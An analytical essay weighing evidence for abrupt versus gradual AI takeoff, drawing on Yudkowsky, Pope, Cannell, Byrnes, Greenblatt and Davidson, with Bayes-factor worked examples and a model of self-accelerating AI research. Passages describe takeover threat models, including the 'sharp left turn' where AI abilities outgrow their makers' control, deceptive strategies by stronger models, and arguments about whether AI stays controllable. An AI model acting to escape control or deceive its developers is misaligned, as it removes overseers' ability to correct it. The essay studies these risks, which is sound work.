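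Ngo accepted that a theory's fit with known facts is evidence for it. But he said that people cleverer than either of them had badly overestimated how well a theory fitted existing data. He thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two examples of general intelligence arising, natural selection and human beings, and that someone lost in a forest without a map still has to guess which way is north.

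Bayes' rule supports Yudkowsky on one point, since an old observation counts as much as a new one if the likelihoods are right. Ngo was worried about hindsight, though, and having no map doesn't remove that worry. Yudkowsky agreed that someone without a map shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with one. The level of confidence therefore needs defending. A guess made without a map might justify a credence in abrupt takeoff of 30% or 50%, but hardly 95%.

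Yudkowsky also demanded predictions from his opponents. When Ngo brought up Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had wondered what detailed predictions it contained, since much of it explains why the theory need not fit the speed of human evolution. The comparison is a little unfair, because the essay includes a test based on world output. Yudkowsky made a stronger point when he told Ngo that he was unimpressed by smooth graphs of past AI progress drawn afterwards, unless someone had been using them at the time to predict the right abilities. By this standard, the part of METR's curve before March 2025, when METR first published it, is weaker evidence than the part since.

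### Falsifiable compared with what?

After talking to Barnett in person, Kokotajlo wrote that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory that makes the same predictions, and that the other theory is then equally unfalsifiable. If the abrupt and gradual views make the same predictions until it is too late, this is unfortunate for us but does not make either less plausible. An honest critic would say that she already preferred the gradual view and has seen nothing that would change her mind.

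The history also annoyed Kokotajlo. He said that MIRI had claimed AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and that most people had denied both claims, then later accepted that AGI was coming and called the rest unfalsifiable. Another defender made this point with an internet cartoon of a dog in a burning room. The prediction that the fire will grow and the dog will die can be tested against the view that the fire will go out, but until the end it can't be tested against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will be fine.

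A commenter, Martin Randall, objected that this isn't what "falsifiable" means, because in ordinary use a theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it. For example, if Jesus came again tomorrow, that would refute the belief that he won't return, but if he didn't come tomorrow, that would refute neither that belief nor the belief that he will. Kokotajlo answered that believers must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against their belief. If they gave it one chance in 10,000 a day, ten years without a return would have a probability of 69% on their view, which is a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favor of the unbelievers.

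Kokotajlo's definition is the right one for deciding how far to update, because a Bayes factor always compares two theories. But it leaves out an asymmetry that Randall noted, which is that a hypothesis takes less risk than its rivals if it allows everything they allow and more. The theory that spreads its probability over ten outcomes is such a hypothesis, so it can be testable against its rival and still risk less on the result.

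The abrupt view is falsifiable in Randall's ordinary meaning of the word. A four-year doubling of world output could settle Christiano's test against it before takeoff, but only the takeoff itself could settle the test in its favor. Its holders therefore can't confirm it beforehand, which is awkward for them but doesn't make the view unfalsifiable.

In a separate discussion, people looked for true theories that would be untestable from a particular vantage point. One example was astronomers in about 100 billion years, when distant galaxies will have passed out of sight. The universe will seem to them to contain a single galaxy, and no observation will show them that they are wrong. Another suggestion was people who have spent their whole lives in a bunker and believe that things simply fall down. Someone pointed out that they could discover gravity by measuring the pull between heavy weights,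 as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s, so some claims that look untestable can be tested with a cleverer experiment.

One participant distinguished claims that cannot be tested even in principle, which are in a sense empty, from claims that are merely hard to check. Abrupt takeoff is clearly the second kind, because its arrival would confirm it. The participant was suspicious of hard-to-check claims that people hold with high confidence. Another participant pointed out that if nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either. A rule that lowered credence in both would be incoherent, since the two credences must add up to 100%.

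In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton doubts that a single test can replace the complicated work of weighing evidence. Readers who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some warnings about AI are logical. If a person can think of a deceptive strategy that present models are too weak to carry out, that is a reason to worry about stronger ones. This is right, and it can justify giving a hypothesis a respectable prior. But logic alone can't tell us how fast a takeoff would be, because that is a fact about actual machines.

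The AI researcher Alex Turner argued that MIRI's view must have been testable all along. Its staff seem to have grown more confident over the years, so by conservation of expected evidence, other observations would have made them less confident. One reply was that people also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem. Another participant had become more pessimistic from watching other people reason badly about AI safety. Those may be exceptions for beliefs about extinction, but they don't apply to Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed, for which he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence.

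### What the abrupt view makes unlikely

When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky said his model "mainly rules out" AI reaching certain levels and then staying there for ten years while companies perfect and spread the technology until world output visibly leaves its trend. Two months later he added that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by even five years in which systems able to raise output dramatically were in use for that purpose. These statements do rule something out, but only loosely, because they apply only once AI is powerful enough and, in his view, regulators may keep output on trend regardless.

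He was bolder about self-driving cars, saying he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised them. In the same follow-up he called this incautious and changed it to "would very tentatively guess". Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, so the forecast failed. Because he had made it tentative, the failure counts against him much less than it would have under the original wording.

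The forecasts about ability are harder to score. Yudkowsky thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that converse like people and are ambitious enough to run their own companies, but are still not much good at science. Chatbots have conversed like people for about four years and have recently become good at some mathematics, but they don't run companies. He also asked himself whether GPT-5 would write sound and correct science papers if it were GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He largely answered "nope", though he could imagine being surprised. OpenAI also trained the real GPT-5 in other ways, so it didn't quite meet his condition. If a system did write such papers, he expected to conclude that it had already learned something deep and was no longer safe, so its success would not have been straightforward evidence against his view.

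The table lists the main observations that would be less likely under the abrupt view as Yudkowsky described it, including two from his conversations with Christiano and his 2025 remarks.

| Observation before the threshold | How firmly he ruled it out | What has happened | His response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output leaves its trend for years | Ten years "mainly" ruled out, five a surprise | Not so far | Has said it would surprise him |
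| Trillions of dollars go into AI | Almost prohibited, then allowed | Well under way | Qualified it during the 2021 exchange |
| AI takes years to cross the human range | Expected a short crossing | About five years, by his estimate | Conceded he had been wrong about the duration |
| Broad abilities from "shallow" learning, as in GPT-3 | Had not expected them so soon | Happened | Counted it as some evidence for the rival view |
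| Self-driving cars on sale | Expected AGI first, then only guessed so | Happened | Softened the forecast before the outcome was clear |
| A slow passage through half-capable systems | "Allowed" | Arguably happening | No concession due |
| AI makes two strawberries identical down to their cells, and the world survives | Did not think it possible | Not so far | None needed yet |

The abrupt view does forbid some things before the threshold, and its best-known advocate has several times accepted evidence against it. On GPT-3, he credited Dario Amodei, then known for expecting large gains from scaling, with something like an advance prediction, and he placed Amodei's view close to Christiano's. In 2021 he already thought the distance from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to believe, because DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to go from professional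 level to world-beating. These concessions belong in the likelihoods, so a further penalty on the prior would unfairly count them twice.

The row on half-capable systems matters most for gradual progress. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity would not move slowly through the range between shallow pattern-matchers and dangerous, goal-directed AI. Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed slow movement through that range, and that he would have no right to complain if it happened, but he did not say how probable he thought it was. If gradualists would have given it a probability of 0.8 and he would have given it 0.3, observing it lowers the odds on an abrupt takeoff by a factor of nearly 3.

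## Do the observed properties of deep learning justify a larger update?

Someone who believes in abrupt takeoff can accept that progress has been smooth so far and reply that the threshold still lies ahead. Some sceptics therefore argue from the causes of the smoothness. If AI has improved gradually because of how neural networks learn, and the same causes still operate at the human level, then this counts against even the version of the abrupt view that predicted smooth progress up to the threshold.

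Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend), presented much of this case in the spring of 2023. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he responded to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk at about 5%. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argued against comparing AI to the rise of human beings. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that this essay won the $50,000 first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who had long studied how to build AGI, argued that spring that the physics of computation makes an abrupt takeoff unlikely.

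### Scale and training data

Pope described progress since GPT-3 as fast but smooth. He granted that performance on a single task often jumps as a network grows, but said that competence across many tasks rises much more evenly. His best evidence was that OpenAI's engineers had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. This counts against the view that ability responds to extra resources as a reactor responds near criticality.

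However, the forecast covered only some aspects of performance, and there are known exceptions, such as the tasks with thresholds that Du, Zeng and colleagues found and GPT-6 Astra's early skill at solving problems without written reasoning. Scaling results from 2023 also could not test self-improvement, because no model then did much AI research. They are stronger evidence against a threshold in what a larger network can do than against one in what happens when networks improve other networks.

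Pope's second observation was that a model's abilities depend mostly on its training data. Engineers designed the Transformer for language, yet models with almost the same design learned to recognise images, process audio and play games. He concluded that vision and language models differ mostly because of their data, and that powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. A system that learns this way should be better at some tasks than others. GPT-4 beat most people on many difficult exams but could not reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected later systems to remain better than people at some tasks and worse at others, without suddenly surpassing them at everything. That contradicts Yudkowsky's old idea that an AI able to do one demanding job would have a whole mind and could soon learn other jobs.

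Pope explained AlphaGo Zero in the same way. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so DeepMind could generate as many games as it liked and score each one without human help. Nobody can generate a million scientific discoveries and score them automatically. Pope added that DeepMind could probably train a network, without human examples, to sort lists better than any person in about a second, and nobody would take this as a sign of an approaching takeoff.

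The contrast between tasks that a computer can grade and tasks that it cannot has held up well, since METR's November 2026 results show the same split. Pope gave no numbers in 2023, but his explanation of Go implied such a gap, and the abrupt view did not.

Pope's emphasis on human data has held up less well. Laboratories now train language models on many checkable problems, so the models learn from their own scored attempts as well as from human writing. If the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands, at least one model has gone beyond everything in its training text. "Abilities follow data" is still defensible if the data include scored attempts, but it then rules out less. A computer can also score much of AI research, for example by measuring how well a new training method performs with a fixed amount of computation. Pope's own account of Go would then allow rapid gains in AI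 research, the ability that matters most for takeoff.

### Has the search already found the good methods?

As Pope understood him, Yudkowsky did not expect the methods of 2023 to reach AGI. He thought the money flowing into AI might lead researchers to stumble on a much better method, and that the world would end shortly afterwards. This belief requires a large overhang, meaning capabilities that existing resources could already produce if somebody had the missing idea.

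Against this, Pope listed eleven kinds of research that sound as though they should have produced such a leap. They include training networks to learn faster, letting networks edit their own weights, training networks to optimise other networks and then themselves, breeding new designs by simulated evolution, and having language models rewrite their own training data. Most of this research does not work very well, and what does work usually combines easily with existing methods. On this view, the simple combination of a big network, a lot of text and some reinforcement learning became standard because it worked better than the cleverer alternatives.

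Yudkowsky had suggested that the missing idea might be learning while running, which people do and AlphaGo Zero did not. Pope at first took this as a claim about training, but Yudkowsky clarified that he meant GPT-4 does not improve each time somebody uses it. Pope replied that this is mostly a choice. Engineers usually collect many attempts, score them, and then update the network in one batch. DeepMind could have updated AlphaGo Zero after every move, and OpenAI could train GPT-4 continuously on its users' conversations, although that would cost more and let malicious users corrupt the model. Researchers have built systems that learn while running, and these are not massively more efficient with data. Pope therefore thought this weakness was already shrinking and did not expect sudden progress from fixing it.

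The failure of eleven lines of research to find a revolutionary method is evidence against such a method, but it is weak evidence unless the research had a good chance of finding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line had a 5% chance of finding the method if it exists. The chance that all eleven would miss it is then 0.95¹¹, or 57%. If no such method exists, they were certain to miss it. The factor against the method is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8, which would lower a credence of 50% to 36%. With a 1% chance for each line, the factor is only 1.1.

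After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, mainstream AI dismissed neural networks for years. Pope pointed out that learning theorists expected very large networks to memorise their data and fail on anything new, and revised their theory only when the networks worked. Someone listing disappointing approaches to AI in the 1990s could easily have included neural networks.

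There was also an overhang in 2023, though not the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Pope described the standard recipe as including a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Laboratories then used much more of it, and progress on Epoch's index sped up. So a method everybody already knew still had an untapped gain, which came as faster progress over many releases rather than a sudden jump. This counts against Pope's claim that nothing large remained, but supports his claim about how improvements arrive.

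### Why people pulled ahead of chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known precedent for an abrupt takeoff is the human lead over chimpanzees. In the "sharp left turn" scenario, which applies this precedent to AI, training produces something inside the system that learns much faster than the training process itself, and its abilities outgrow its makers' control. Pope thinks humans did make such a turn, but for a reason that does not apply to AI.

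An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learns dies with it. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes those very slowly. People pass on some of what they have learned through culture. Pope estimated what this is worth:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

Pope assumes in the first line that a brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, and in the second that only one part in ten thousand of this learning enters the shared culture. He rounds the result to get a rough, conservative estimate that culture advances a hundred thousand times faster than biological evolution. The estimate treats one brain update as worth at least one generation of selection. On this account, the brain improved smoothly, and the abrupt change came when its learning began to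 accumulate in culture instead of being lost.

No AI laboratory discards learning on that scale. To copy the human case, a developer would have to run billions of learning steps inside each step of some slower search, delete the learner, and start again. Pope argues that this difference makes evolution a poor reason to worry about AI. Researchers have tried mild versions of the nested process. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learner than on the outer search, but later work removed nearly all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. Laboratories do train each model from scratch, but they would gain little by recovering the lost effort. If each model uses ten times the computation of the one before, all its predecessors together used about 11% as much (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …).

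But culture may only move the threshold elsewhere. If people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten handovers on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10). At 95%, it survives about twenty. A small, smooth improvement in each brain can therefore steeply increase how much a society accumulates. AIs that struggle to build on one another's work might cross a similar threshold, and one that affected AI research would closely resemble the threshold in the original theory.

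Critics also objected to Pope's rule that we can learn nothing from a precedent once we understand its mechanism and find that the mechanism does not apply to the new case. Applied consistently, the rule would discard most arguments from past cases, including some that sceptics of an abrupt takeoff like. For example, steamships and explosives improved for reasons unrelated to neural networks, yet AI Impacts' record of their progress is one of the better grounds for doubting an abrupt takeoff.

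Refuting an argument for abrupt takeoff should also undo only the update that the argument caused. Suppose somebody gave abrupt takeoff 40%, then moved to 60% because of the chimpanzee argument. If Pope completely persuades her that the argument fails, she should return to 40%, but no lower on this ground. Somebody who was never moved by the argument should not update at all. Pope himself wrote that fast takeoff remains possible, either because AIs contribute to AI research until progress accelerates sharply, or because they gather training data much faster than human scientists do. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human case, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

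### Efficient brains

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell addressed the narrower claim that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and that the question was mostly about efficiency. Engineers can improve one quality of a young, inefficient technology without giving up another, but as the technology matures it approaches a frontier where every gain requires giving something up. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the human brain to be so far from that frontier that better software could outperform it by roughly a million times on the same hardware. Cannell thought that brains are already reasonably close to the frontier.

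One objection is that chimpanzee brains are presumably efficient too, yet humans became far more capable. Cannell's answer is much like Pope's. He regards the human brain as a standard primate brain, scaled up somewhat and trained for longer. He says humans gained their lead when language linked brains into tribes and nations, and that AI cannot repeat this transition because it happens only once.

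The claim that such a transition happened "only once" is hard to defend. People had fire and stone tools for a very long time before farming, and the industrial revolution sped up growth again without any change in the brain. Machines may also be able to make further transitions, because an AI can copy itself completely, while most of a scientist's intuition is lost when she dies because she can put only a small part of what she knows into language.

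A reader asked Cannell why software could not go further in whatever direction separates Einstein from an average person. Cannell replied that much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, so a genius is closer to a mutation-free version of the human design than to an improved one. He added that of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived, he would not call any ten times Einstein. That suggests a plateau, but only for brains that must fit through a birth canal and run on food, and a factory-sized artificial mind would have neither limit. Cannell's argument makes a takeoff inside one small computer less plausible, since a project that must grow by adding hardware needs time and money. It applies less to a company that already owns enormous data centres. Progress since 2023 is also a weak test of his limits, because much of it came from using more computing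 power.

*AI is easy to control*, which Pope wrote with Nora Belrose later in 2023, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, mainly because developers can inspect and adjust a network directly, which nobody can do with a person. It argues that control will extend to superhuman AI because each controllable generation can help control the next. This assumes that successive generations are fairly close in capability, so the argument relies on a gradual takeoff and is not evidence for one.

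### A method nobody has found yet

These observations all concern current deep learning. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked whether everyone could agree in advance to disavow Pope and Belrose's essay if powerful AI came from a meaningfully different kind of training. Belrose refused, saying her arguments apply to nearly any system whose developers directly adjust its internal circuits. She may be right about control, but her reply doesn't address how quickly such a system would improve.

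In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a different method because he thinks that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that language models lack it. The human cortex consists of about 100 million broadly similar repeating units, and he believes it is more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans have used it to learn farming, physics and how to run companies, without any redesign. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how it works, and none yields a simulation with practical uses.

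Byrnes and Pope both think the brain is mostly a simple and general learner that gets its abilities from experience. Pope thinks deep learning has already converged on the brain's principles, with a lot of prediction and a little reinforcement, whereas Byrnes thinks the important algorithm is still missing. The success of Transformers across many fields supports the view they share, but doesn't by itself show which of them is right about deep learning.

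Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive that language models cannot, reaching superintelligence will take zero to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the scenario AI 2027 allows for comparable progress. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and possibly only a single training run. He thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to both train and run a human-level system. Unlike Yudkowsky's, his argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks the decisive part will be over by the time the AI is good at AI research.

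Like the defender of the village-idiot chart, he attributes the slow progress of language models to imitation, since human text contains only what people already know. He expects a brain-like system to resemble AlphaZero, DeepMind's general game-playing program, which learned without human games. Such a system would take a long time to become competent and then pass the human level with little extra work. If that is right, the years AI has spent in the human range are a side effect of one training method.

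### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt does not assume that language models will reach superintelligence, so showing that they won't would not refute him. His main answer is that it can take a long time to make a simple idea work. He says someone could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, but developing them took many years of research.

Byrnes asks gradualists what would still slow progress on a new method after it had become impressive. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, even while already beating them at some tasks. Reaching the brain's efficiency would take a while, and companies would meanwhile run the inefficient version in the data centres they had built for language models. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a huge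 cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

Greenblatt replies that developers could add imitation to the new method too. People learn by copying others, and a machine could do far more of it than any person has time for. Even if the brain's algorithm uses little imitation, engineers who want early results will look for a way to add some. Byrnes finds this implausible. He asks us to picture a woman with a module in her head that makes her repeat whatever she hears in a similar context, and thinks it would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt says language models benefit from imitation in a different way. Training on miscellaneous computer code makes a model better at many other things.

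The record supports Greenblatt more than Byrnes here, though not decisively. If imitation explained the slow passage through the human range, progress should have slowed as models approached the limits of human text, then leapt when developers added a method that doesn't imitate. Reinforcement learning is such a method, and its arrival coincided with faster growth on METR's and Epoch's measures but no visible leap on either. A defender of the imitation explanation can correctly reply that developers applied reinforcement learning to networks already shaped by human text. But Greenblatt expects any company to apply the next method that way too.

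He disputes the AlphaZero comparison too. Chess and Go programs took many years to cross the human range, and programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players first. He estimates that, for self-play, ten times more computation improves a program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase near the top of the human range, so the same climb would take roughly 40,000 times more.

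Byrnes suggested that language models are like the older Go programs and the new method is like AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, if so, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new method overtook them, which is far from the "brain in a basement" scenario.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that evolution keeps a change only if it is immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, and engineers should be able to profit from the early ones. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so the new method would look impressive only when the work was almost finished. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that researchers already know about any other parts of the brain that would help language models. A second commenter added that people who copy a finished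 machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Someone who reproduces a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place. Byrnes also argues that profitable fields sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, though he concedes that such cases are rare.

Byrnes similarly used the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a problem that remained unsolved despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, thezvi reported a proof credited partly to a language model. Byrnes expects such models to remain research aids in the same class as a search engine. If the proof holds up, it would count against that forecast, at least in mathematics.

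### Splitting the abrupt view

The evidence from deep learning should therefore count very differently against two versions of abrupt takeoff. In one, the takeoff comes from scaled-up deep learning. In the other, it comes from a later method. Call the evidence E: large networks improve fairly smoothly with scale, gain abilities where they have data or marked practice, respond to many improvements instead of one discovery, and become useful long before they match people at everything. These likelihoods are invented:

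- If takeoff will be gradual, E has a probability of 0.6.
- If takeoff will be abrupt and come from deep learning, E has a probability of 0.1.
- If takeoff will be abrupt and come from a later method, E has a probability of 0.5.

The last figure is close to the first because a theory about an undiscovered method implies little about language models. It is a bit lower because the theory holds only if language models stop short of AGI, and they have already come further than most people who thought AGI would require a different method would have guessed.

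Let s be the share of a person's credence in abrupt takeoff that she had placed on deep learning. The Bayes factor is then

0.6 ÷ (0.1 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s))

For someone who began at 50% on abrupt takeoff as a whole, the result depends almost entirely on s:

| Share on deep learning (s) | Bayes factor | Abrupt, from deep learning | Abrupt, from a later method | Abrupt in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
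| 100% | 6 | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 2 | 6% | 28% | 33% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| 0% | 1.2 | 0% | 45% | 45% |

Better evidence about deep learning can't change the factor much, because it wouldn't count against the credence someone had placed on a later method. Even if E were impossible on the deep-learning version, the factor would rise only to 1.2 ÷ (1 − s), which is 2.4 for someone who had divided her credence equally between the two versions.

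The share must be the one she held before the evidence came in. Someone who began in the 80% row can't switch to the 20% row afterwards because it is more comfortable. Her credence in the later method rose from 10% to 13%, while her total fell from 50% to 23%. Yudkowsky's own share is hard to determine. In an early essay he ridiculed the hope that a machine would think because its builder had built it as a neural network, which suggests a low share. But he later treated AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, both products of deep learning, as evidence for his side. Anyone who did the same was relying on deep learning to show how a takeoff would go, and belongs nearer the top of the table.

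The 0.5 for the later method will also change, because each new thing language models can do makes it less likely that AGI needs something else. If the probability of their success by 2026 were only 0.3 under that version, the total would fall to 25% for an even split and to 33% for someone who had put everything on the later method. Mathematical proofs and OpenAI's rising success rate on research tasks favour 0.3, while METR's results on tasks that need judgment favour 0.5. These factors also overlap heavily with those for smooth curves and for revenue, since the same networks produced all three, so multiplying them together would count much of the same evidence more than once.

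The remaining case for an abrupt takeoff now depends mainly on how a new method would arrive. Greenblatt has given about a 65% chance that AGI comes essentially from language models, if it comes before 2035. Suppose someone accepts this and gives an abrupt takeoff a 5% chance if AGI comes from language models. If she agrees with Byrnes enough to give it a 50% chance if AGI comes from a new method, her total is 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 50%, or 21%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from a method nobody has found. If she instead agrees with Greenblatt that a new method would also first appear in a weak and expensive form, and lowers the 50% to 10%, her total is 7%.

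## What does gradual progress show if the acceleration is expected later?

A takeoff could also become abrupt without any new method. Deep learning might keep improving at its usual pace until AI can do AI research as well as people can, and then speed up because AI has taken over the research. Anyone who expects this also expects progress to look gradual beforehand. The theory predates most of the growth in time horizons and revenue. In 2018 Christiano described AI taking over AI research step by step, and in 2023 Davidson built a forecasting model around the same process. Gradual progress therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the years before the acceleration may still contain evidence about whether it will come.

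### Davidson's model

Davidson started from an existing forecasting method in which AGI becomes possible once the largest training runs use as much computation as training AGI would take. The computation used in the largest runs rises as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, while the computation needed for AGI falls as researchers find better algorithms. In the older version, algorithms improved at a fixed rate. In Davidson's version, progress in chips and algorithms depends on research effort, and AI supplies a growing part of that effort before AGI exists.

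He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do them all. His best guess was that training the second system would take 10,000 times more computation than training the first, counting better algorithms as extra computation. He expected this adjusted total to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold. Closing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold annual growth, four years at tenfold, and two at 100-fold.

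Part of that growth comes from AI itself. Davidson expected automation to reach AI research before the rest of the economy, so AI would probably be doing at least 20% of research tasks by the start of takeoff. Researchers who hand over a fifth of their work have 1.25 times as much time for the rest (1 ÷ 0.8). Davidson estimated that research would speed up by a factor of about 1.3 at that point, and about 1.8 with 40% of tasks automated. In his simulations, this feedback made takeoff about two and a half times shorter.

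He gave the following probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, and warned that they were not robust:

| Takeoff shorter than | 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | All cognitive tasks, if AGI takes far less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

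Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15%, even if progress stays continuous. The gap between partial and full automation might be small. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and he estimated that tripling a neural network's size takes only about ten times as much training computation. But the gap might be large. Machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that would never have automated the rest.

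Smooth progress since 2019 fits his three-month takeoffs about as well as his ten-year ones. These takeoffs differ in the size of the gap and how fast AI can cross it, and past performance gives little evidence about either.

### How many doublings does research buy?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the part of this process that could run fastest. They supposed that AI does all AI research and that nobody adds any more chips. Progress would then have to come from software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else except hardware. If progress still kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

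Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson give a toy example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. One researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles the software's efficiency, so the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

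Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far above human ability they lie.

The dividing line is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last. To apply this to real research, Eth and Davidson define a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles:

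software = constant × (total effort)^r

While people do the research, how fast effort grows depends on hiring and budgets. If software doubles r times for each doubling of total effort, and total effort doubles g times a year, then software doubles r × g times a year. For example, if r is 2 and total effort doubles every year, software doubles twice a year.

Once AI research is automated, doubling the quality of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so monthly research effort rises in proportion to software quality. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles both software quality and monthly effort, so the next doubling of cumulative effort takes less time. If r is below 1, monthly effort less than doubles, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential at a constant rate.

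This makes r a little like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but r can be above 1 for decades without an explosion, because the feedback loop stays open as long as the researchers are people.

### Two worlds with the same past

Two worlds with different values of r can show the same AI progress. In this invented example, r is 1.4 in the accelerating world, and research effort doubles 0.71 times a year, or about every 17 months. In the fading world, r is 0.7 and effort doubles 1.43 times a year, or about every eight months. Software doubles about once a year in both, since 1.4 × 0.71 and 0.7 × 1.43 both come to about 1, so anyone who tracks only what AI can do sees the same curve.

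Then AI takes over the research. How fast the worlds separate depends on one further assumption, which is easier to see in the form economists use:

growth rate of software = constant × effort^λ ÷ software^β, with r = λ ÷ β

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. After automation, effort is proportional to software, so with β set to 1 the growth rate is proportional to software^(r − 1). In the accelerating world, each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^0.4, or 1.32, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. The multiplier in the fading world is 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

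| | Accelerating world | Fading world |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Doublings of research effort per year, before automation | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Doublings of software per year, before automation | 1 | 1 |
| Growth of research effort over four years, before automation | 7-fold | 52-fold |
| Length of each doubling after automation, compared with the last | 0.76 | 1.23 |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | under 4 months | about 30 months |

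Eth and Davidson instead assume, for simplicity, that no effort is wasted when many researchers work at once (λ = 1). The multipliers then become 0.82 and 1.35. The speed changes, but progress still accelerates in one world and fades in the other.

The one-month first doubling is also their example. The computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so effort would jump once AI could do the whole job. The fading world would therefore also have a very fast year, with six doublings in its first eleven months.

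Someone who doesn't know which world she lives in can't find out from the smooth curve, because it is equally probable in both. Its Bayes factor is exactly 1, and a century of equally smooth data would not change that. Smoothness is therefore not evidence against a later acceleration. Other data from before automation can still help distinguish the worlds, since research effort grew sevenfold over four years in one and 52-fold in the other.

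Suppose someone estimates that effort grew tenfold. If such estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a tenfold estimate is about 16 times as probable in the accelerating world as in the other, and a 50% credence in the accelerating world should rise to 94%. If they are typically off by a factor of four, the estimate is only twice as probable there, and 50% should rise to 67%. Gradual progress is therefore evidence for a later acceleration if it took little extra effort, and evidence against one if it took enormous extra effort.

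### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of practice it takes | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

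They got the last figure by dividing the median yearly improvement in algorithms (28%) by the yearly growth in programmers and computer-science graduates (about 7%), and they advise readers to be especially skeptical of it. The image-recognition figure seems the most relevant because those systems use deep learning.

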